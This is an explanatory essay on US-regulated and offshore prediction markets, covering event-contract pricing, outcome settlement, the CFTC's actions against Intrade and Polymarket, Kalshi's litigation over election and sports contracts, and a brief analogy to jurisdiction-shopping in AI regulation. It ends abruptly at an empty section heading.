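# US-Regulated and Offshore Prediction Markets: What Their Split Shows About AI Regulation

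## What a prediction market is and what makes it onshore or offshore

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether a stated event will happen, such as a party winning an election, a team winning a title or inflation passing a certain level. Onshore exchanges hold a licence from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Americans can legally trade on these exchanges, the largest of which is Kalshi. Offshore exchanges sell much the same product but have no CFTC licence and are not allowed to serve people in the United States. The best known is Polymarket's international exchange, though the company also runs a separate, licensed exchange for Americans.

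### The contract and its price

That product is the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract covers whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and a "yes" share costs 0.62 dollars. A trader buys 100 shares for 62 dollars. If the Fed cuts rates, the shares pay 100 dollars, a profit of 38 dollars. If it does not, the trader loses the 62 dollars. Someone else has bought 100 "no" shares at 0.38 dollars each, so the two stakes add up to the 100 dollars that the winner collects. Both traders can also sell before the meeting. If the price of "yes" rises to 0.75 dollars, the first trader can sell for a profit of 13 dollars.

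People read the price as a probability because, if the true chance of a cut is *p*, a "yes" share is worth *p* dollars on average. Buying it at 0.62 dollars therefore earns an average of *p* − 0.62. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to make 8 cents a share by buying "yes", while one who puts it at 55% expects to make 7 cents by buying "no". Buying "yes" pushes its price up and buying "no" pushes it down, until traders no longer see a profit in moving it. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a legal briefing for Congress, gives the same reading, but only for liquid markets, where people can trade quickly without moving the price much.

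Even in a liquid market, a contract's price only approximates the event's probability. *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026), by the law firm Katten, points out that prices reflect what traders want as well as what they believe. A supporter, for example, may pay too much for shares in a favourite team. Fees also distort prices slightly, as does the wait for a payout. If the event is two years away, the exchange pays no interest on stakes and a savings account pays 4%, a contract with a 62% chance of paying $1 is worth only about 57 cents today. Prices still seem useful as estimates. Katten cites a Federal Reserve working paper from February 2026 in which forecasts based on a licensed exchange's prices matched or beat those of professional economic forecasters.

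### The order book and the exchange

Traders trade through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the cheapest "yes" shares on offer are 200 at $0.62 and then 300 at $0.64. Someone who wants 500 at once buys both lots and pays an average of $0.632 per share. In a thinner book, with fewer shares on offer at each price, the same order would reach higher prices and cost more. An offer to buy "yes" at $0.62 also matches an offer to buy "no" at $0.38, because the two buyers together pay in the $1 that one of them will win.

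The exchange writes the contracts, runs the order book and charges fees, but it does not normally take the other side of the trade. *Prediction Market Monday*, a series of explainers from the Digital Chamber, an industry group, emphasizes that there is no "house" that profits when a customer loses. That is fair, but an exchange that earns fees on every trade still gains from more trading, whoever wins. Many of the stakes are small. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* sampled nearly 12,000 accounts on Polymarket's offshore exchange and found that the typical user's average trade was worth $6.50.

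Every trade on a licensed exchange must also pass through a registered clearing house, as the law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains. The clearing house stands between the two traders and makes sure the winner gets paid. This has been easy with event contracts because both sides put up their maximum loss at the start. It will become harder if margin trading spreads, because a trader on margin posts only part of the possible loss. The CFTC has approved at least one platform to offer margin trading, according to Katten.

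### Who decides what happened

Most contracts settle without dispute because the outcome is clear, such as whether the Fed cut rates. Disputes arise when a contract's wording doesn't cover what happened. If traders bet on whether a minister will "leave office by 30 June", and the minister resigns on 29 June with effect from 5 July, both sides can argue that they won. Exchanges try to prevent such disputes by writing rules in advance. According to Polymarket, the rules for each market on its offshore exchange specify the source that determines the outcome, the end date and how ambiguous cases are treated.

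If the rules do not settle the matter, the offshore exchange relies mainly on a system outside the company, the UMA Optimistic Oracle. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* sets out the steps. A user proposes an outcome and stakes a bond, usually $750. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by staking the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome becomes final, which is why the oracle is called "optimistic." Otherwise, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the question, with votes in proportion to their holdings. Holders of winning shares then redeem them for $1 each.

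The process is quick and open to anyone, but it has two weaknesses. First, it works only if someone is watching during those two hours. The guide describes the steps to explain how a market on an Astros–Dodgers baseball game was settled wrongly. Second, because votes are weighted by holdings, large holders have the most say, including any who have bet on the answer. The trade publication InGame describes a documented history of manipulation.

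Onshore, the exchange is responsible for determining outcomes. At Polymarket US, the company's own markets team does this, InGame reports. A licensed exchange must enforce the terms of its contracts and provide a way to resolve disputes where appropriate, and it could lose its licence if it doesn't. The details of these duties are still unsettled. In March, the CFTC requested public comment in *Prediction Markets* (2026) on what it should expect of exchanges when traders dispute whether an event has occurred.

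### A derivative or a bet

American law has two descriptions of the 62-dollar purchase, and they lead to different regulators.

The federal government describes the event contracts traded on prediction markets as swaps, a type of derivative. The Commodity Exchange Act, which gives the CFTC its powers, counts as a swap any contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". An interest-rate decision plainly qualifies, and the CFTC holds that event contracts in general do too. The CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on exchanges it licenses. Exchanges can also list event contracts as futures, which the CFTC regulates too. If the event directly affects the finances of a single company that issues securities, the contract may instead be a "security-based swap", as WilmerHale's *Want To Get Into CFTC-Regulated Event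 Contract Markets?* (2026) explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates those.

In the states' view, a trader who stakes money on an uncertain outcome is placing a bet, and a business that takes bets needs a state gambling licence. This view is easiest to understand for sports, which reportedly make up more than 85% of trading on Kalshi. A person who puts $62 on a football team to win $100 risks the same money for the same possible gain on an exchange as with a bookmaker.

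Almost any event has some possible economic consequence for somebody, so a broad reading of "potential" in the definition covers most of what a bookmaker sells. Defenders of the broad reading answer that the consequences are real. For example, a hotel near a stadium loses business when the local team is eliminated early, and could buy a contract that pays in that case. Critics reply that few customers trade to hedge such losses. The CFTC has argued both sides. Under earlier leadership, it treated trading in Kalshi's election contracts as gaming, until a federal court rejected that reasoning in 2024. The states and the CFTC are now in court over whether federal law displaces state gambling law for these contracts. Outside the US, South Korea blocked Polymarket in August 2026 for facilitating illegal gambling (Dawson, 2026).

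### What the licence involves

An exchange that offers swaps or futures to the general public must register with the CFTC as a designated contract market. An exchange registered as a swap execution facility can serve only institutional and other large traders. The Digital Chamber counts 25 designated contract markets, each of which must follow 23 "core principles".

Several of these are important for event contracts. The exchange must give traders impartial access and protect customers' funds. It must list only contracts that are not readily open to manipulation, watch trading for signs of abuse, and limit or monitor position sizes where needed. From 29 January 2027, it must also collect data on who its traders are, under a reporting rule described in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026).

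A CFTC-regulated exchange can list a new contract without the agency's approval if it certifies, at least one business day before trading starts, that the contract complies with the law. The CFTC may then bar contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Exchanges certified about five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. CME Group (2026), which runs rival exchanges and so has a commercial interest in the matter, complained to the agency of "uneven and at times non-existent enforcement" of the listing rules. It pointed to "mention markets", which pay out if a particular person says a particular word. These contracts are hard to reconcile with the rule on manipulation, because that person wholly controls the outcome.

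A licence does not guarantee that an exchange's controls work. In February 2026 a payment processor was rejecting more than 80% of Polymarket's US deposits as fraudulent, and the head of compliance resigned after writing up the problem, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Tupikova (2026) in *WSJ: Polymarket Dropped a Laundering Control*.

### Three venues compared

Polymarket is a useful case because it now operates both onshore and offshore. It left the American market after a 2022 settlement with the CFTC and returned in late 2025 by buying a licensed exchange. Its executives describe the two operations as separate, according to the Associated Press' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). The table compares both operations with Kalshi, drawing on that report, InGame, and two consumer comparisons, DeFi Rate's *Kalshi vs. Polymarket* and Sports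 Illustrated's *The Difference Between Kalshi vs Polymarket*.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket (offshore) | Polymarket US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC licence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Identity check | Yes | Generally none | Yes, with government-issued ID |
| Currency | US dollars; crypto deposits convert to dollars | USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar | US dollars |
| Who settles outcomes | The exchange, under the contract's terms | Mainly UMA: proposal, challenge, vote | The company's markets team |
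| Permitted customers | People in the United States, among others | People outside the United States and other blocked places | People in the United States, except Nevada (April 2026) |

The offshore exchange also lists far more contracts than Polymarket US. Americans can look at its markets but not trade in them, InGame notes.

A venue is offshore because it lacks a US licence and therefore may not serve American customers, not because of its geography or technology. Polymarket's offshore exchange runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, but the CFTC's request for comment treats blockchain-based markets as something the agency's existing rules might cover. Identity checks matter most for enforcing the bar on American customers, because an exchange that knows its customers' names and addresses can refuse the ones it may not serve. Polymarket's offshore exchange relies on a geoblock,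 which rejects orders from blocked regions. Polymarket describes it as a check of the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and gives a rough location. The check shows where the connection appears to be but gives little information about who is using it.

### Jurisdiction-shopping, and why AI comes into it

Jurisdiction-shopping means choosing where to operate, or where to appear to be, to come under more favourable rules. Providers do it when they decide where to seek a licence and which customers to turn away, and users do it when they disguise their location or open an account through someone in a permitted country. Each practice encourages the other, since an offshore exchange is worth more to its owners if barred customers can still reach it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a rule that the CFTC proposed in June 2026 would have the agency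 consider whether banning a contract was likely to push trading to less regulated markets overseas.

AI raises the same question. The European Union, China and individual American states have written different rules for it, but people can use many AI services from anywhere with an internet connection. A developer can train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access in a third. It can also withhold a service from places whose rules it dislikes, though people there can try to use it anyway. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it at home without needing continued access to a service.

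Despite the resemblance, a lesson from prediction markets applies to AI only if the mechanism behind it also exists in AI and evidence about AI supports it. Traders gather where other traders are because each needs someone to trade with. A person asking a chatbot to check a contract needs no such partner, so a lesson that depends on that need fails the first condition. Location blocks meet the first condition because they work in much the same way on an exchange and on an AI service, and people can evade them by the same means. But the number of Americans who evade Polymarket's block doesn't show how many people evade an AI developer's, because the two groups want different things and run different risks. Estimating the second number requires evidence on AI users.

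## How federal law pushed operators offshore and brought them back

An exchange needs a CFTC licence to offer event contracts to the American public, wherever it is based. For more than a decade, though, a licence was of little use to companies that wanted to offer contracts on elections or sports, because the agency opposed both. Some companies offered such contracts without a licence, and the CFTC pursued those that served Americans. In 2024 and 2025, a court ruling and a change of leadership at the agency removed most of the barriers, and Polymarket returned to the US market by buying an exchange that already had a licence.

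### Intrade

Intrade was the best-known prediction market of the 2000s. According to Powell (2015), a legal commentator, two Irish companies ran it from Dublin and shared directors, office space and equipment. Intrade's customers traded on elections, the choice of a pope and the capture of Saddam Hussein.

Many of those customers were American. GBH's *All Bets Are Off* (2012) reports that when the CFTC first acted against one of the companies, Trade Exchange Network (TEN), in 2005, it found that as much as 40% of Intrade's customers were in the US. TEN paid $150,000 and agreed to stop offering prohibited contracts to Americans and to add pop-up windows telling them which contracts they couldn't trade.

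TEN broke the settlement. A federal judge later found that the two companies let US customers trade 5,503 prohibited contracts between September 2007 and June 2012. TEN failed to block 2,027 of the contracts it was supposed to close to Americans and lifted blocks on others, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders "Prediction Market" Companies to Pay* (2018).

The CFTC (2012) sued both companies on 26 November 2012. It accused them of selling options to Americans outside a licensed exchange, and of falsely certifying that Intrade kept ordinary retail customers out. The options allegedly included contracts on gold and currency prices, US economic figures and acts of war. David Meister, the agency's head of enforcement, said it would intervene in prediction markets "wherever they may be based" if their American business broke the law. Ireland's central bank had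 helped with the investigation, so being based in Dublin offered little protection. Within hours, Intrade told its US customers to start closing their accounts.

Intrade closed to everyone in March 2013, less than four months after losing its American customers. That loss probably hurt the company, but it cited "financial irregularities" and withheld payments to members while it investigated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Irish online betting site Intrade shuts down over 'irregularities'*. *Why Intrade failed* (Gandel, 2013) suggests that American law had hurt Intrade long before the lawsuit, because doubts about its legality kept some users away and made the market less successful than it could have been.

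In 2015 the court ruled that Intrade's contracts were commodity options within the CFTC's jurisdiction. In 2018, five years after Intrade shut down, it imposed a $3 million penalty. The companies also gave up almost $250,000, which went to US customers. The filing of the lawsuit had already ended Intrade's American business.

Techdirt's *Go Ahead and Short Your 'InTrade Will Come Back' Contract* (2013) notes that Intrade had asked the CFTC to regulate its trading. The agency had already granted the first licence for a prediction market to HedgeStreet in 2004, according to its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (June 2026). But a licence would not have covered the election contracts that made Intrade famous. In 2012, the year it sued Intrade, the CFTC refused to let Nadex, a licensed exchange, list election contracts.

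### The 2022 order against Polymarket

Polymarket began as an American company, registered in Delaware and based in New York City. From at least June 2020 it ran its markets without a licence, using smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold traders' stakes and pay out automatically.

On 3 January 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced that it had charged Polymarket and settled the case at the same time. Polymarket agreed to pay $1.4 million, wind down the markets that broke the law and commit no further violations. It had until 14 January to stop offering those markets, according to Katten's *Facilitator of Smart Contracts Protocol Fined $1.4 Million by CFTC*. Polymarket's cooperation reduced the penalty, according to Proskauer's *CFTC Issues Cease and Desist Order to Binary Options Operator* (2022).

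Polymarket's technology did not protect it from the CFTC. Traders could use the smart contracts without going through the company's website, but the CFTC found that substantially all trading volume had come through the site, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). This made it easier to treat Polymarket as the operator of an exchange rather than a publisher of software.

In its 2022 order, the CFTC also found that Polymarket's contracts were swaps, which meant that Polymarket had been running an unlicensed derivatives exchange. The CFTC now relies on the same classification to protect licensed exchanges from state gambling law.

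Polymarket could obey the order by getting a licence or by turning Americans away. It turned them away and kept its main exchange open to people elsewhere. Unlike Intrade, which had always been foreign, Polymarket became an offshore operator by giving up its home customers. The Associated Press reports that Americans regularly found ways around the restriction.

### Kalshi's case over election contracts

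Kalshi, which the CFTC licensed in 2020, chose to challenge the agency's limits while operating under that license. The Commodity Exchange Act's "special rule" lets the agency ban an event contract only if it involves a listed activity, such as gaming or illegal activity, and is contrary to the public interest. In 2011 the agency adopted a stricter regulation, Rule 40.11, which banned contracts involving any of the five listed activities without the public-interest analysis that the Act appears to require, as the law firm Cahill (2026) explains.

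In 2023 Kalshi asked to list contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC refused, arguing that trading on an election is gaming and that the contracts involved illegal activity because many states ban betting on elections. Kalshi then sued the agency.

The dispute was over the meaning of "involve". The CFTC said a contract involved gaming if buying it amounted to gambling. Kalshi argued that the event itself had to be a game or a crime, and that an election is neither. If staking money on an outcome is enough to make a contract gaming, as the CFTC's reading implies, nearly every event contract is gaming and the other items on the list are largely redundant. The agency could reply that an election, unlike a change in interest rates, is a contest, and that people have long bet on contests.

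In September 2024 a federal district judge in Washington ruled for Kalshi. The contracts did not meet the first condition for a ban, so the court never decided whether they were contrary to the public interest (Mayer Brown, 2026). The CFTC appealed, but an appeals court declined to suspend the ruling in the meantime, and Kalshi listed election contracts before that November's vote.

The agency dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the presidential administration changed. The appeals court never ruled on the question, so Kalshi's victory rests on one trial judge's reading of the statute, which other courts need not follow.

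### One company, two exchanges

In July 2025, Polymarket announced that it was buying QCEX, a little-known derivatives exchange with its own clearing house, so it obtained a licence without applying for one itself. The acquired companies kept their legal identities, but QCX LLC does business as Polymarket US and QC Clearing LLC as Polymarket Clearing, according to Dechert. Polymarket US opened at the end of 2025. That December, CFTC staff lifted a condition that had barred intermediaries, so customers could trade on the exchange through brokers as well as directly.

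The separation that Polymarket's executives describe between the two exchanges depends on staff as well as on differences in technology and currency. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that Polymarket had hired a chief compliance officer from the brokerage Robinhood, and former Justice Department and FBI officials to run enforcement and surveillance. The assurances about this separation come from the company itself, and most of the people responsible for it had only just started work at the time of the report.

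Polymarket US and Polymarket's international exchange share an owner, a name and a basic product. According to the Associated Press, customers will barely notice a difference apart from how they fund their accounts, although Polymarket US has more rules. Todd Phillips of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, described the international exchange to the AP as the place "where anything goes".

Because Polymarket's US and offshore exchanges share a name, an American who sees a video about winning money on Polymarket may not know which exchange it promotes, or that there are two. In June 2026 Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, asked the CFTC to look into allegations that Polymarket had used simulated trading sites, staged transactions and undisclosed paid influencers. They were particularly concerned about promotion of the offshore platform, according to PYMNTS's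 *CFTC Investigation of Polymarket Broadens Compliance Questions for Prediction Markets* (2026). Polymarket says it is investigating its marketing.

The CFTC has reportedly opened its own investigation. The 2022 case was about whether Polymarket had registered, but the new inquiry also covers marketing, consumer protection and compliance, according to an Anderson Insights analysis that PYMNTS summarises. If the offshore exchange did advertise to Americans, its geoblock would look less like a sincere attempt to keep them out.

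Polymarket has also asked the CFTC to let Americans trade on its main exchange, which would remove much of the reason for running two exchanges. In July 2026 the Associated Press still described the main exchange as legally closed to Americans, and the CFTC's rules since then have not changed that. Approval would be hard to reconcile with the agency's requirements for other exchanges, so Polymarket would have to add identity checks and replace the outside vote on disputed outcomes, or persuade the CFTC to make an exception.

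### The CFTC's new rules

In February 2026 the CFTC (2026) withdrew a June 2024 proposal that would have classed more types of event contract as contrary to the public interest. It then started writing rules more favorable to the industry. By early December it had taken the following steps.

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest determinations | Proposed in June, final on 4 December | Replaces blanket bans with a two-step test |
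| Licensed sportsbooks | Issued in October, in force on publication | Excludes their bets from the definition of "swap" |
| Definition of "swap" | Proposed in October | Would write event contracts into the definition |
| Access by state | Interpretation issued in November | Exchanges must stop blocking US states or explain why within 30 days |
| Reporting and trader identity | Final on 23 November, applies from 29 January 2027 | Moves event contracts to the reporting system for futures |
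| Retail advertising | Proposed on 3 December | Would restrict advertising to retail customers |

The public-interest rule has the most effect on what an exchange can sell. For example, Rule 40.11 banned contracts on whether one country will invade another because they involve war. Under the June proposal, the CFTC would still first ask whether the event involves a listed activity, which an invasion does, but it would then have to decide whether trading the contract is contrary to the public interest. It would weigh how useful the price is as information, how much the contract threatens the integrity of the market, and whether the exchange can police it. War, gaming and illegal activity each have additional factors.

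The proposal also adopts Kalshi's reading of "involve", which looks at the event and not at the act of trading on it. The CFTC would weigh a list of factors for and against sports contracts, and would probably reject contracts on games of pure chance. According to Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*, the CFTC expects clearer rules to shorten reviews and reduce disputes about which contracts are covered. One weakness is that people can trade a contract before the agency finally rejects it, because exchanges certify their own contracts.

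The final version still replaces blanket bans with a two-step test. Gayed (2026) notes in the investor newsletter *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that it came a day after the agency proposed strict rules on advertising to retail customers. An exchange may therefore be able to list more contracts while facing tighter limits on promoting them.

The reporting rule addresses an older problem with the system exchanges normally have to use to report swaps, which suits large trades between institutions better than millions of small ones. CFTC staff had therefore written letters promising not to enforce parts of that system against particular prediction markets. In return, the exchanges had to clear every contract, hold the full stakes and promptly publish the time, size and price of each trade. The rule's proposal drew on 16 such letters, which the agency planned to withdraw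 once the rule took effect, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts*.

Futures reporting focuses on who holds large positions, and the proposal set the default reporting level at 25 contracts. That level is very low for contracts that pay a dollar, since a trader buying at 62 cents per contract would reach it with $15.50. Tupikova reports that the final rule includes a requirement on trader identity, which should help investigators find a person who trades on inside knowledge or splits a position among several accounts.

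The two October measures concern the meaning of "swap". If the CFTC argues that a contract on a football game is a swap, an ordinary bet on the same game looks like one too, and bookmakers are not licensed derivatives exchanges. The agency's answer is to exclude licensed sportsbooks from the definition and propose to include event contracts (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the proposal would cover contracts on sports, politics and culture. The agency aims to put these contracts beyond the states' authority, so the proposal bears on the appeals now in the courts. Critics can object that the agency is drawing a line by who sells the product, when the customer's risk may be identical.

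The boundary between the CFTC's swaps and the Securities and Exchange Commission's security-based swaps is also unsettled. In June the two agencies asked the public for objective criteria to distinguish them, and their examples included event contracts, according to RegAlert's *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of "Swap" and "Security-Based Swap"* (2026).

None of these measures directly regulates offshore venues. The public-interest rule governs what registered exchanges may list and clear, and the reporting rule governs the data they must collect. Offshore exchanges remain subject to the older ban on offering these contracts to the American public without registering, which led to the cases against Intrade and Polymarket. A broader definition of "swap" might make such cases easier to bring, though the CFTC brought one in 2022 without it. The CFTC has left blockchain-based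 markets and event contracts traded outside licensed exchanges to possible later rules.

The measures may still change how attractive offshore trading is. If licensed exchanges can list more contracts, their customers have less reason to trade offshore. Collecting more identity data gives people who want to stay anonymous, including those trading on inside knowledge, more reason to do so. Under the CFTC's current instructions, an unlicensed exchange must keep out all Americans, while a licensed one may not turn them away because of the state they live in, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing*.

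### Offshore from where?

A CFTC licence has no force in other countries, so an exchange licensed in the US is an offshore operator to customers and gambling regulators elsewhere. One example is Kalshi, which announced in October 2025 that it would accept customers in more than 140 countries.

Polymarket faces the same problem in other countries. It stopped French residents from trading in November 2024, after France's gambling regulator began to examine it. Singapore blocked the site around the start of 2025, Romania's regulator blacklisted it in October 2025, and South Korea blocked it in August 2026. These governments treat Polymarket as unlicensed gambling, much as American states do, and its purchase of QCEX did not satisfy them. Polymarket has resolved its position in one large market, but it would have to do so again in each country that requires a licence.

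### Why Polymarket came back

Polymarket returned partly because a licence became attainable and valuable, and partly because the CFTC's new leadership stopped opposing what Polymarket wanted to sell. If the value of a licence matters more, operators should stay onshore as long as business is good. If the agency's leadership matters more, a future change in leadership could push them offshore again.

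Operators had a clear commercial reason to return to the United States, because staying out meant leaving most of the growth in trading to a rival. Trading on licensed prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC. The Associated Press reports that combined volume at Kalshi and Polymarket, apparently measured monthly, rose from $9.75 billion in October 2025 to $26.6 billion by July 2026, and that investors valued Kalshi at $22 billion.

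"Attainable" is imprecise, because a licence had been available since 2004. The change was in the range of contracts that a licence holder could offer. The 2024 ruling opened up elections, and it came while the CFTC was still fighting Kalshi, so it wasn't the result of new leadership at the agency. That ruling alone might have been enough to bring Polymarket back.

The timing, however, favours the political explanation. Polymarket announced the purchase ten months after the ruling but only two months after the CFTC dropped its appeal. While the appeal was pending, anyone who bought a licence to offer election contracts risked losing the right to offer them. The timing is suggestive at best, since finding and buying an exchange also takes time. The administration also changed just four months after the ruling, so there was little time to see whether operators would return under an agency that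 still opposed them.

Sports provide better evidence, because the judge in Kalshi's case ruled only on elections and Rule 40.11 kept its flat ban on gaming contracts until this month. In 2021, another licensed exchange, ErisX, withdrew its proposed contracts on American football games while the CFTC was reviewing them. By 2026, sports reportedly made up most of the trading on Kalshi. The CFTC had become less willing to enforce the rule, even though its text had not changed. The agency has since gone further and sued states that tried to apply their own laws to prediction markets.

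Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is an investor in Polymarket through the venture capital firm 1789 Capital, as the Associated Press notes. That doesn't show that the investment influenced the CFTC, which has reportedly opened an investigation into Polymarket under the Trump administration.

The ruling made a licence worth having for election contracts. The change of leadership made it worth far more by letting sports contracts trade, because sports are most of the business. Permission for sports contracts was also easier to reverse than the ruling's effect until the CFTC began putting its new position into formal rules. A future commission that wanted to restore the blanket ban would now have to go through a new rulemaking and defend it in court, though it could still use the public-interest test to refuse sports contracts one at a time.

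## How states challenge federally licensed markets

A CFTC licence makes an exchange legal under federal law, but most states argue that it does not allow the exchange to take sports bets from their residents. When Kalshi sued Nevada's gambling regulator, 39 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief on Nevada's side.

Four federal appeals courts, each covering several states, ruled on the dispute in 2026. Kalshi won the first case, against New Jersey, in the Third Circuit (*KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty*, 2026). It lost to Nevada in the Ninth Circuit in August (*KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad*, 2026) and to Ohio and Tennessee in the Sixth Circuit in September (*KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler*, 2026). In November the Fourth Circuit ruled for Maryland.

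The cases depend on preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Kalshi argues that Congress gave the CFTC sole authority over swaps on licensed exchanges, and that its sports contracts are swaps, so state gambling law can't apply to them. The states dispute each of these claims.

### From a letter to an injunction

Kalshi began offering sports contracts in January 2025, and by March both New Jersey and Nevada had sent it cease-and-desist letters. Kalshi sued the states in federal court and asked for preliminary injunctions, which stop a state from enforcing its law while a case continues. To get one, a company must show it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment can't repair. Judges also weigh fairness and the public interest.

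The appeals courts have ruled only on Kalshi's chances of winning, and none has issued a final decision on whether states can regulate sports contracts. The Third Circuit requires a "reasonable" chance, which can be below 50%, while the Ninth Circuit asks whether the company is likely to succeed. These different thresholds may explain some of the disagreement, but the judges also read the statute differently.

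### The exclusive-jurisdiction clause

Kalshi and the CFTC argue that the agency's "exclusive jurisdiction" under the Commodity Exchange Act bars states, as well as other federal agencies, from regulating federally licensed prediction markets. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Argues for Federal Preemption of State Gambling Law*, the CFTC also argues that Congress removed language protecting state authority in 1974 to make preemption complete, then extended the exclusive-jurisdiction clause to swaps in 2010.

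The states also have good arguments. The Supreme Court has said the clause was meant to separate the CFTC's work from that of the Securities and Exchange Commission and other regulators. The same provision preserves the authority of state regulators "except as hereinabove provided". Congress expressly overrode certain state gaming laws in another part of the Act, so it knew how to override them when it wanted to.

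The Ninth Circuit nevertheless agreed with Kalshi on this point. The judges reasoned that the words "except as hereinabove provided" would have no purpose if the clause left state authority intact. But they read the clause as covering only the types of transaction it lists. It doesn't cover immediate sales of cryptocurrency, for example, which licensed exchanges can also offer. Kalshi therefore needed to show that its sports contracts were swaps.

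The Sixth Circuit held that federal law would not displace Ohio's or Tennessee's gambling laws even if the contracts were swaps. Kalshi might therefore win a case in Nevada with a better argument that its contracts meet the definition of a swap, but that argument would not be enough in Ohio or Tennessee.

### Whether a sports contract is a swap

Kalshi relies on one of six parts of the definition of "swap". That part covers a contract whose payment depends on the "occurrence, nonoccurrence, or the extent of the occurrence" of an event with a potential economic consequence. The Third Circuit majority found this easy to apply because the result of a game can affect sponsors, advertisers, television networks, teams and local businesses, and the Act doesn't require a closer link to finance. Even Judge Roth, who dissented, thought the contracts fit a plain reading of the words, but left the question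 open.

One objection to treating sports contracts as swaps is that a game is an event but its result is only an outcome, so the Super Bowl taking place would be an "occurrence" but a particular team winning it would not. The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of this argument, noting that people don't ordinarily call a team's margin of victory an event. The distinction is awkward because it could exclude much more than sports. The winner of an election is also an outcome, but the judges sent Kalshi's election contracts back to the trial court without deciding whether they are swaps.

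The states have a better argument about the words "associated with", which exclude almost nothing if any economic effect is enough. The Ninth Circuit therefore required an inherent link between the event and its economic consequence. It noted that the rest of the swap definition mostly concerns financial measures and instruments, such as interest rates, currencies and securities. Judge Lee, who agreed with the outcome, doubted that one New York Mets loss in a 162-game season has the kind of consequence a swap requires.

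The definition also includes weather and emissions swaps, which complicates the argument. The judges said only that these are unlike the winner of a game. A state could add that weather directly changes crop yields and demand for heating, whereas the result of a game matters to businesses mainly because people follow it. That distinction is convincing for a routine baseball game or a bet on one player's touchdowns, but less convincing for a championship that brings a team and its city substantial business.

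Under Kalshi's reading of the Act, ordinary sports bets also look like swaps, which members of the public may not enter into outside a licensed exchange. If a Kalshi contract that pays when the Las Vegas Raiders win by more than 7.5 points is a swap, a customer who places the same bet at a Caesars sportsbook seems to have broken federal law. Roth pointed out that a bet between neighbours on a ping-pong match would raise the same problem.

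The Third Circuit majority called such examples far-fetched and noted that federal agencies can narrow the definition by rule. The Ninth Circuit replied that Kalshi already lists table tennis matches, and that if an agency has to exclude such bets, Congress's definition must already have included them. The CFTC's October rule excluding licensed sportsbooks solves much of the practical problem but doesn't address that objection.

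The Ninth Circuit also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a matter of great economic and political importance. Americans wagered almost $150 billion on sports in 2024, according to the states' brief. Congress added swaps to the Act through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. The judges thought it implausible that Congress had used a few general words in that law to make the CFTC a national gambling regulator.

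The exemption Kalshi claims would be very large in practice, because an exchange can offer much of what a sportsbook offers. Kalshi's supporters can reply that the exemption would cover only trading on licensed exchanges, which the federal government has regulated for about a century, but sports brought in 95% of the company's revenue in 2025, according to the Ninth Circuit. Kalshi had also advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states", which made it harder to deny that its customers were betting.

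As a fallback, Kalshi argued that its contracts were futures or options on an "excluded commodity", a category that includes some events. The Ninth Circuit rejected this too, because the Act requires events in that category to be associated with an economic consequence, and a potential consequence is not enough.

### The clause on gaming

The Act's special rule, which lets the CFTC ban gaming contracts on public-interest grounds, is probably Kalshi's best textual evidence. If a contract on a game could never be a swap or a future, Congress would have had little reason to let the agency decide whether to ban it. Lee wrote that the provision gave him pause because it seems to allow some gaming contracts.

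The states reply that the special rule also covers activity that is illegal under state law. A federal judge in Maryland took this to mean that Congress expected at least some state laws to operate alongside the Act. The states could also point to the CFTC's Rule 40.11, which bans gaming contracts outright. Kalshi had listed its sports contracts by certifying that they complied with the agency's rules, even though Rule 40.11 prohibited them.

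The courts disagreed about how much the CFTC's inaction mattered. The Third Circuit stressed that the agency had not acted against any sports contract. The Ninth Circuit thought this couldn't take away the states' authority. It reasoned that if an exchange listed a contract that paid out when someone died, and the CFTC failed to remove it, nobody would conclude that the states had lost their power to regulate life insurance.

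Kalshi's defense of its earlier court victory on election contracts also hurt its position against the states. In 2024, the company told an appeals court that a contract on a sporting event was "the classic example" of one involving gaming, and that Congress did not want sports betting on derivatives markets. The Ninth Circuit quoted these statements and agreed with them. Kalshi's old brief can't settle what the statute means, but it makes the states' reading hard to dismiss.

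Once the CFTC's new public-interest rule takes effect, the Ninth Circuit's argument from Rule 40.11 will no longer apply to new cases. The judges said the old rule would control only until the agency amended it. But the new rule doesn't remove the court's separate grounds for concluding that sports contracts probably aren't swaps.

### Field and conflict preemption

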